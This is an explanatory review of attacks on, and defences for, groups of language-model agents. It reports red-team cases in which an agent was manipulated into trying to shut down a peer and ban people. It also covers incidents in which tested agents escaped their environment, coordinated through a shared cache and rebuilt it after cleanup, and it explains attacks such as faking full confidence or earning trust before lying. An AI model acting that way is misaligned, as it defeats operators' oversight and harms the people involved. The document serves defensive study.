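*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the published case closest to the missing experiment. In February 2026, the team ran six agents on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to email, chat, files and a computer's command line. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used the model Kimi K2.5, and two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

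#### An agent turned against the others

One researcher, who had no authority over Ash, persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for managing a chat server. Ash stored a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. Later versions contained new instructions, including one to try to get other agents to shut down. Ash tried this on Flux by sending it manipulative emails. It also removed people from the server, including other researchers, because the document listed them as banned.

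Ash refused about half the time at first. The researcher reworded the instructions, sometimes in response to Ash's stated reasons for refusing, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Ash also sent the document to Jarvis without being asked, which could have given the researcher influence over a second agent.

Here an outsider deliberately tried to use one agent to disable another. Only Ash had hostile instructions, and the attempt did not lead to several agents attacking each other.

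#### Accusations and self-removal

An agent from outside the group accused Ash of stealing a password, without any prompting from the researchers. Ash had agreed to keep a researcher's made-up password secret and then, at the researcher's request, tried to delete the email that contained it. After Ash described the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the accuser put Ash on a list of "arrests". It seems to have read a criminal motive into a true but confusing story, much as Anthropic's agents did with each other.

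In a test after the two weeks had ended, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and told it that a named person was dangerous. Ash emailed the warning to all its contacts and tried to post it on Moltbook, but couldn't because its account was temporarily suspended. Several members of the lab asked about the message within minutes. The target was a person rather than an agent, but the claim spread much like the accusation against Charlie. One agent trusted a false source, and its contacts then received the claim from an agent they knew.

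An attacker may be able to remove an agent from a group without using other agents. An agent named Ash had published researchers' names without their consent. One of the researchers rejected each remedy Ash offered and demanded a larger one. Ash eventually agreed to leave the server and stopped responding to other users, though its owner reversed this with a single message.

People can also remove the wrong agent. Before one of the tests, an owner saw two agents replying to each other, concluded they were stuck in an endless loop and took Flux offline. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages.

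#### When agreement was only partly earned

Doug and Mira each received an email from a researcher who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected these claims, and Mira praised the "good redundancy" of having two agents reach the same conclusion.

But both agents had relied on the same check. They messaged the owner's chat account to ask whether it was genuine, and the person using it said yes, as an impostor also would have. If the email had been true, both would have made the same mistake, so their agreement added little evidence, as with the payment agents that copied each other's votes.

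On another occasion, a disagreement between Doug and Mira was useful. A researcher separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two agents discussed it, Doug pointed out that the researcher was making the same series of requests to both of them and seemed to be probing their systems. Mira accepted the criticism and said it would refuse such requests in future. Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted.

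An attacker could exploit the same openness to a colleague's warning by spreading a false one. Doug's warning was based on requests that Mira had also received, so Mira could check it against its own records. The agents that joined the attack on Charlie had no comparable evidence.

#### What these cases can support

Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses and did not estimate how often they occur. They also recorded failed attacks. In one, an agent refused to broadcast hidden instructions to other agents, even though a researcher tried several disguises.

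The setup was also less secure than OpenClaw's developers recommend. Several people who did not own the agents could talk to them directly, and the agents had unrestricted access to the command line on their own machines. In most cases a person started the exchange, so the study is better evidence of how people can turn agents against each other than of how often agents turn on each other unprompted.

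### No known attack outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, no publicly known real attack has exploited disagreement between AI agents. The best-known incidents with several agents involved too much cooperation, or the wrong kind of cooperation. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reviews three of the most prominent.

The largest incident occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents coordinated by using a shared software cache as a message board. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. OpenAI once cleared the message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again.

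Anderson knows of no evidence that any of the agents tried to stop the attack or report it. Disagreement might have helped here. However, agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat on the test, so peer pressure may have strengthened their behaviour without starting it.

In the second incident, copies of Mythos 5 that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. They used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. In the third, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 ran a spying campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude split the campaign into harmless-looking tasks and give them to other Claude agents, none of which was given enough information to identify the campaign.

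The hackers used the fact that their agents held different information to keep the agents from noticing a shared purpose. An attacker can also use such differences to divide a group, but these agents had no dispute with each other, and a dispute would have hurt the campaign.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. As the agreement games showed, a group that an attacker has stalled or divided can look like one that failed on its own, and an operator may restart it without ever looking for a cause. Companies also have little reason to publish such failures. Anthropic said that real behaviour inspired its experiment, which suggests that agents already interfere with each other outside the laboratory, but nothing in its account indicates that an attacker was involved.

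## Defences and how they did in tests

Most defences researchers have tried against hostile members change whom an agent listens to. An agent may ignore a message because its value is extreme, its sender seems unsure, the agent thinks the content is poor, or the sender has often been wrong. A newer approach trains the agents to resist persuasion instead of filtering messages.

### Discarding extreme values

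In W-MSR, each member discards the most extreme values it receives and averages the rest by a fixed formula. Language-model agents don't follow a fixed formula, so Anand and Pappas apply a similar filter before the numbers reach the model. If B members may be hostile, ordinary software removes the B highest and the B lowest numbers that an agent has received. The model receives only the remaining numbers and chooses its next number freely.

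Without the filter, two hostile members often kept 15 honest agents from agreeing. With it, groups agreed almost every time, even with more hostile members than the classical bound allows. Beyond that bound, some attacker could defeat the group, but the attackers in these tests were much weaker than that. They had instructions to push towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes values, and nobody told them about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker who proposed numbers inside the honest range could evade the filter.

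A designer rarely knows how many agents in a group are hostile. In another test, the filter was always set for six attackers, while the true number was zero, two or four. Filtered groups agreed in all ten games in each condition. Unfiltered groups agreed in six games with no attackers, three with two attackers and two with four. The filter helped even when every agent was honest, presumably because agents that see only a few middle values have less to disagree about.

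The filter made little difference on a network where agents could hear from only some of the others, because there were so many links that honest agents mostly agreed without the filter.

### Weighting answers by confidence

For questions that have a right answer, Zheng and colleagues proposed CP-WBFT, which gives more influence to agents that are more confident. It works as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question, and a "probe" gives the answer a confidence score from 0 to 1.
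2. Each agent compares its score with its neighbours' scores and adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour.
3. For each answer that remains, the system averages the confidence of the agents that support it. The answer with the highest average wins, and the number of supporters matters only in a tie.

Zheng and colleagues tried two probes. One asks the agent to state its confidence. The other reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer, and uses a simple classifier to estimate whether the answer is right. The classifier is trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

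Suppose the supplier agent answers "refuse" to the €48,000 bill with a confidence of 0.9, while the other two agents answer "approve" with confidences of 0.6 and 0.7. Both adopt the supplier agent's more confident answer, and the group refuses a bill that a majority vote would have approved. The company wants this result if the supplier agent is the only one that can see the bank register. But an insider could get the bill approved just as easily by answering "approve" with a claimed confidence of 1.0.

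#### Six faulty members out of seven

In the main test of CP-WBFT, six of the seven agents were "Byzantine", though under the classical bound a group of seven can tolerate at most two. When the method used the activation probe and every agent could communicate with every other, all seven still ended with the right answer to every question. This doesn't contradict the bound, which applies to a different problem from the one tested.

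| | Classical theorem | Test of CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Honest members must reach the same decision | Agents must find the right answers to ten chosen questions |
| Faulty members | May lie in any way and tell different members different things | Weaker models that answer normally |
| Confidence | Members have no reliable sign of who is honest | The faulty members' confidence scores are honest |

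The honest agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B and the six faulty ones on its predecessor, Llama 3 8B. Zheng and colleagues chose questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong. At the start, one agent in seven had the right answer. The probe had to pick out a better-informed agent from six others that weren't trying to hide their mistakes. That would be useful in the payment group, but it is no evidence that the group could withstand six agents working against it.

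The perfect score is unlikely to hold more widely. In a separate check, the activation probe correctly judged only about 85 per cent of mathematics answers. The probe also needs access to the internals of every member's model, which an attacker who brings their own agent has no reason to grant.

Stated confidence needs no such access, but it worked much less well. On questions about safety, it raised the agents' average accuracy only from 26 to 30 per cent when all of them could receive one another's messages. In a star network with a faulty agent at the centre, accuracy fell from 17 to 4 per cent.

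### Letting the receiver judge

Lee and colleagues object that a dishonest agent can report any level of confidence. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent instead scores the other agents' replies itself. It ignores the lowest-scoring replies, up to a fixed number, as long as they score below its own answer. If none of the remaining replies improves on its answer, the agent keeps it. Otherwise, it writes a new one using those replies and their scores.

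The tests compared SAC with CP-WBFT in groups of seven agents: four with a strong model, two with a weaker model, and one attacker that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table shows how often most of the honest agents ended with the right answer when every agent received messages from all the others. The tests in the last row used three attackers and no weaker agents.

| Questions | Strong model | CP-WBFT | SAC |
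|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4o mini | 49% | 78% |
| Common sense | GPT-5 | 17% | 83% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics exam | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT 2025, a mathematics tournament | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 93% |

CP-WBFT fails when attackers claim full confidence, because no answer can have an average confidence above 1.0. The table is less informative about how much SAC helps. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents answered every tournament question correctly before any discussion, but only 93 per cent after six rounds of SAC with the attackers present, so voting without discussion would have been better. On competition mathematics, the strong agents fell from 81 to 78 per cent, while the weaker ones rose from 26 to 34 per cent. SAC seems to limit the harm of talking to an attacker while letting weaker agents learn something from stronger ones.

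This protection is expensive. Each agent calls its model once for its first answer and twice in every later round, once to score and once to rewrite. For seven agents and six rounds, that makes

7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91

calls, compared with seven for a simple vote.

SAC also depends on the honest agents' judgement. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent could give correct replies low scores and keep its own wrong answer. The attacker in their tests replayed stored answers from a weaker model, so it couldn't tailor its arguments to the other agents' replies.

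### Choosing an answer without a leader

Some protocols appoint a leader and have the other members accept or reject its proposal. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe two weaknesses of this design. A hostile leader wastes a round, and several in a row can delay the group for a long time. The group may also accept a mediocre proposal when another member has a better one, because it votes on only one proposal at a time.

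Their system, DecentLLMs, has no leader. It divides the agents into workers and evaluators:

1. The workers answer the question without talking to one another.
2. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores and combine them with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores.
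4. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

With a single criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median. Suppose three honest evaluators give an answer 88, 84 and 82 points, and two hostile ones give it 0. The mean is

(88 + 84 + 82 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 50.8

but the median is 82, so the hostile scores do little damage.

Jo and Park tested this on one question with eight honest evaluators. The system still chose a correct answer with six hostile evaluators, but with seven it chose the hostile worker's answer, even though the honest evaluators still outnumbered the hostile ones. The hostile worker was easy to spot because its answers contained advertisements and altered numbers. An attacker with a plausible wrong answer would probably need fewer hostile evaluators. The honest evaluators were also unreliable. One wrong answer received 83 points, while a correct one received 56.

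On 100 exam questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times, compared with 64 and 50 for two leader-based designs. The comparison favours DecentLLMs, because Jo and Park simulated the other two designs by assuming that the leader always proposed the worst answer that could still win enough votes. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds however many agents were hostile, while the leader-based designs took longer with each additional hostile leader.

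The workers never talk to each other, so an insider among them can't persuade the others, but they also can't share facts. If only the supplier agent can see the bank register, the payment group would depend on the evaluators to recognise that the supplier agent's answer is the best informed.

### Weighting members by their record

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, explain how a group moves towards an attacker's view with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people influence one another. In this model, an agent's next belief combines its first belief, its current belief and its peers' beliefs:

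next = γ × first + (1 − γ) × [α × current + (1 − α) × weighted average of peers]

The number γ measures how strongly the agent holds to its first belief, and α measures how reluctant it is to move from its current one. Both lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the orders agent puts the probability that a changed account number is genuine at 0.1. One honest colleague agrees, while an insider insists on 1. If the orders agent weights them equally, its peers' average is 0.55. With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, its next belief is

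0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55) = 0.28

If it gives the insider only a tenth of the weight, the average falls to 0.19 and its next belief to about 0.14.

If the honest agents have no lasting attachment to their first beliefs (γ = 0), a single insider that never changes its view eventually brings them all round to it. The model fitted real discussions well, accounting for 85 to 98 per cent of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs across six language models.

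#### What the model suggests

In the model, a group can protect itself by adding honest agents, making them more stubborn or giving the attacker less weight. Tests with language models broadly confirmed this. Growing the group from four to eight members generally reduced the damage. Instructions that made honest agents more stubborn and persuasive also helped, except with the smallest language model, which remained highly vulnerable. But stubbornness also makes it harder for honest agents to agree with each other.

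An insider at the centre of a star is harder to stop. In groups of six, it turned honest agents from right answers to wrong ones 65 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent when every agent could hear every other and 24 per cent when the insider was at an outer point. Giving the insider less weight can't help in the model, because the outer agents hear nobody else. In the example, the orders agent's belief would settle at 0.7 if the insider were its only contact. A company that uses an orchestrator therefore needs some other protection in case it is hijacked.

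#### Earning trust, then lying

Abedini and colleagues tested three ways for a system's owner to set the weights. In the warm-up version, the owner first asks ten questions with known answers and squares each agent's accuracy. An agent that gets 80 per cent right receives a weight of

0.8² = 0.64

while one that gets 50 per cent right receives 0.25. Squaring widens the gap between good and poor agents. The owner prints these weights beside the agents' messages and instructs every agent to follow trusted colleagues over a simple majority. The weights then stay fixed.

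With spot checks, every agent's weight starts at 0.5, and the owner updates the weights on a random fifth of the real questions. The third version combines both methods.

The table shows how often the attacker got an honest agent to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. In the last two columns, the attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly before it began to lie.

| Model | No defence | Spot checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker earns trust | Both methods, attacker earns trust |
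|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up helped every model against an attacker that lied from the start, but it was far worse than no defence against one that first earned trust, because the owner's instructions told the honest agents to follow the liar. Spot checks undid much of the damage, but the attacker still did better with three of the five models than against an undefended group.

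Abedini and colleagues call this a worst case, since the attacker knew which questions belonged to the warm-up. But an insider that lied only about one large payment wouldn't need that knowledge. Only one question in five gets a spot check, so the lie would probably go unchecked. The owner also needs questions with known answers that resemble the decision an attacker would target. The company could use old bills it has already investigated, but they may not include the kind of fraud the insider would attempt.

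#### Attacks on reputation

In these tests, the owner sets the weights from known answers, so a rumour can't change them. Many systems instead let members rate one another, so an attacker could lower an honest agent's standing with a false accusation, like the one against Charlie on Microsoft's platform. If the weights must add up to 1, the influence the honest agent loses also passes to the other members, including the insider.

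Judging messages directly would avoid relying on members' opinions of each other. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) do this using a model's attention, a measure of how much it draws on each part of its input. They built a dataset of more than 20,000 messages, in which each untrustworthy message had exactly one fault, such as a factual error, a contradiction or bias. Simple classifiers learned to recognise the faults from the attention patterns. The system can then block suspicious messages, and it keeps a record for each sender so the owner can isolate repeat offenders.

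Such a record still counts against whoever sent the message. An attacker could give an honest supplier agent a bad record by altering its messages in transit or feeding it forged documents. The owner might then remove the only member able to detect the fraud.

### Training agents to resist persuasion

Ju and colleagues used their trained insider to prepare the honest agents for attack, a method called adversarial training. They ran debates with the insider and recorded what each honest agent had read before it replied. The agent's model then wrote several alternative replies to the same material. They labelled a reply "consistent" if its answer matched the one the agent had given at the same point in a debate without the insider, and "swayed" if it didn't. They then used about 5,700 pairs of replies to train the model to prefer the consistent ones.

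This method teaches the model to give the answer it would have given without the insider, even if that answer is wrong.

### The same attacker against four defences

In November 2026, Ju and colleagues compared adversarial training with versions of W-MSR, CP-WBFT and SAC. Each group had three honest agents and one insider. The filters needed some changes:

- Exam answers have no order, so their W-MSR ignores the dissenting colleague whose answer has the least support. In the number game, it removes the highest and lowest values.
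- Their CP-WBFT hides colleagues that are less confident than the agent itself. It measures confidence by the probability that an agent's model gave to its answer, which is harder to fake than a stated figure. It leaves out the final step, which would have imposed a group answer.
- Their SAC ignores at most one colleague.

The table shows the honest agents' accuracy in the debates and how often they agreed in the number game. A dash means Ju and colleagues did not run that test.

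| Defence | Debate accuracy, no attack | Debate accuracy, attack | Agreement, no attack | Agreement, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 25% | 46% | 14% |
| W-MSR | 68% | 46% | – | 23% |
| SAC | 68% | 37% | 25% | 14% |
| CP-WBFT | 68% | 32% | 72% | 14% |
| Adversarial training | 71% | 69% | – | – |

Ju and colleagues did not retrain the insider against any of these defences, so an insider trained against them could do more damage than the figures under attack show.

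#### Why the filters fell short

The W-MSR filter does well against crude attackers. When a disruptor in the number game chose its positions at random, it raised agreement from 30 to 66 per cent, above the 46 per cent that undefended groups reached with no attacker. The trained insider evidently did not rely on positions or messages that stood out as the random positions did.

In a debate, a lone insider usually begins with the least-supported answer, so W-MSR is likely to remove it. Once the insider persuades one colleague, its answer has two supporters, and the filter may remove an honest agent instead. In the payment group, this version of W-MSR could do harm from the start. If only the supplier agent has noticed the changed account number, its colleagues would ignore it as a lone dissenter.

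CP-WBFT helped honest agents agree but gave them no protection in the number game. Its modest benefit in debate may be partly due to the experiment's design. Ju and colleagues fixed the insider's wrong answer in advance, and the insider's model wrote only the argument for it. The model often assigned that answer a low probability, which the filter could detect. The filter would not have this signal against an attacker whose model assigned the false answer a high probability.

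SAC made agreement harder even when nobody was attacking, possibly because the number game has no right answer, so the scorer had little to judge. The scoring instructions also included a warning that one response might be malicious, and a similar warning lowered agreement in the ETH Zurich games.

#### What adversarial training leaves open

Adversarial training removed almost all the damage in debate. Under the strongest earlier attack, which they had not met in training, the trained agents were 68 per cent accurate, compared with 43 per cent for untrained agents. This suggests they learned something more general than how to recognise one insider's style.

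How long the protection would last is unknown. In the trust-weighting tests with Qwen3-235B, the warm-up cut the attacker's success rate to 3 per cent, but the rate rose to 61 per cent after the attacker adapted by learning to earn trust first. Ju and colleagues could run a similar test by training a new insider against the hardened agents, then hardening the agents again.

Agents that have learned to keep their answers may also ignore another agent that is right. The debates showed no sign of this, since accuracy without an attack rose slightly. But every agent in a debate saw the same question, whereas in a hidden-profile task only one member has the decisive fact, and the others have to change their minds to succeed. Ju and colleagues did not test the hardened agents on such a task.

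The method also requires retraining the honest agents' model. A company that rents access to a closed model may not be able to do this, and if the agents in a group belong to different companies, every company would have to take part.

### Measures outside the discussion

Developers can also limit the damage without making agents better judges of one another. They can verify who sent a message, cap how long a discussion lasts, decide in advance what happens if it fails, and refer disputes to a person. The tests of filters, trust weights and adversarial training did not measure the effect of these steps, so the evidence for them comes mostly from theory and incidents.

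#### Verified identity

Agents in Jo and Park's system sign their messages with cryptographic keys. Signatures prevent impersonation and can expose an agent that sends conflicting messages to different agents, as Lamport and colleagues proved. Jo and Park assume the keys are secure, however, and don't test what happens if an attacker steals one. Valid signatures also don't show that two agents are independent. Unless someone controls who gets a key, one attacker can register several agents, as the attacker on Microsoft's platform did with the three false auditors.

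Verifying an agent's identity also doesn't establish what it has the authority to approve. The orders agent could accept evidence from the supplier agent but refuse to let it authorise a payment on a manager's behalf. Anthropic's coding agent can similarly treat an approval relayed by another agent as untrusted. Anthropic's documentation includes no measurements of how often its checks stop an attack.

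#### Time limits and fallbacks

A time limit keeps an insider from prolonging a discussion forever. Microsoft's exercise gives some practical evidence for such limits. They eventually stopped the message that kept circulating among agents, but only after it had run up costs.

Jo and Park recommend a generous time limit because different models take different amounts of time to answer. A strict limit may exclude an honest agent that is slow, but a generous one gives an attacker more room to delay.

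The group needs a fallback for when time runs out. Leader-based systems typically appoint a new leader and try again, but a series of hostile leaders can exploit this. If the payment group paid or refused by default, it would reward an attacker who can stall it, so it could instead hold the money until ordinary software has checked the bank register.

#### Referral to a person

A person can settle disputes that the agents have no authority to resolve, such as contradictory instructions from two managers. Some agents in Anthropic's experiment asked for a person to step in, but it did not compare groups that could refer disputes to a person with groups that couldn't.

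Referring disputes to a person works best if agents rarely fail to agree when there is no attacker. In Ju and colleagues' number game, more than half of the undefended groups failed even then. If a company's agents failed that often and it referred every failure, staff would have to handle most ordinary cases, and an attacker could overwhelm them by causing more disputes.

The person also needs evidence from outside the discussion. In the two-week study by Shapira and colleagues, an owner took an agent offline after misreading its exchange with another agent. A clerk who reads only the payment agents' messages could make a similar mistake. A clerk who also has the bank register could check the account number there without first deciding which agent to believe.
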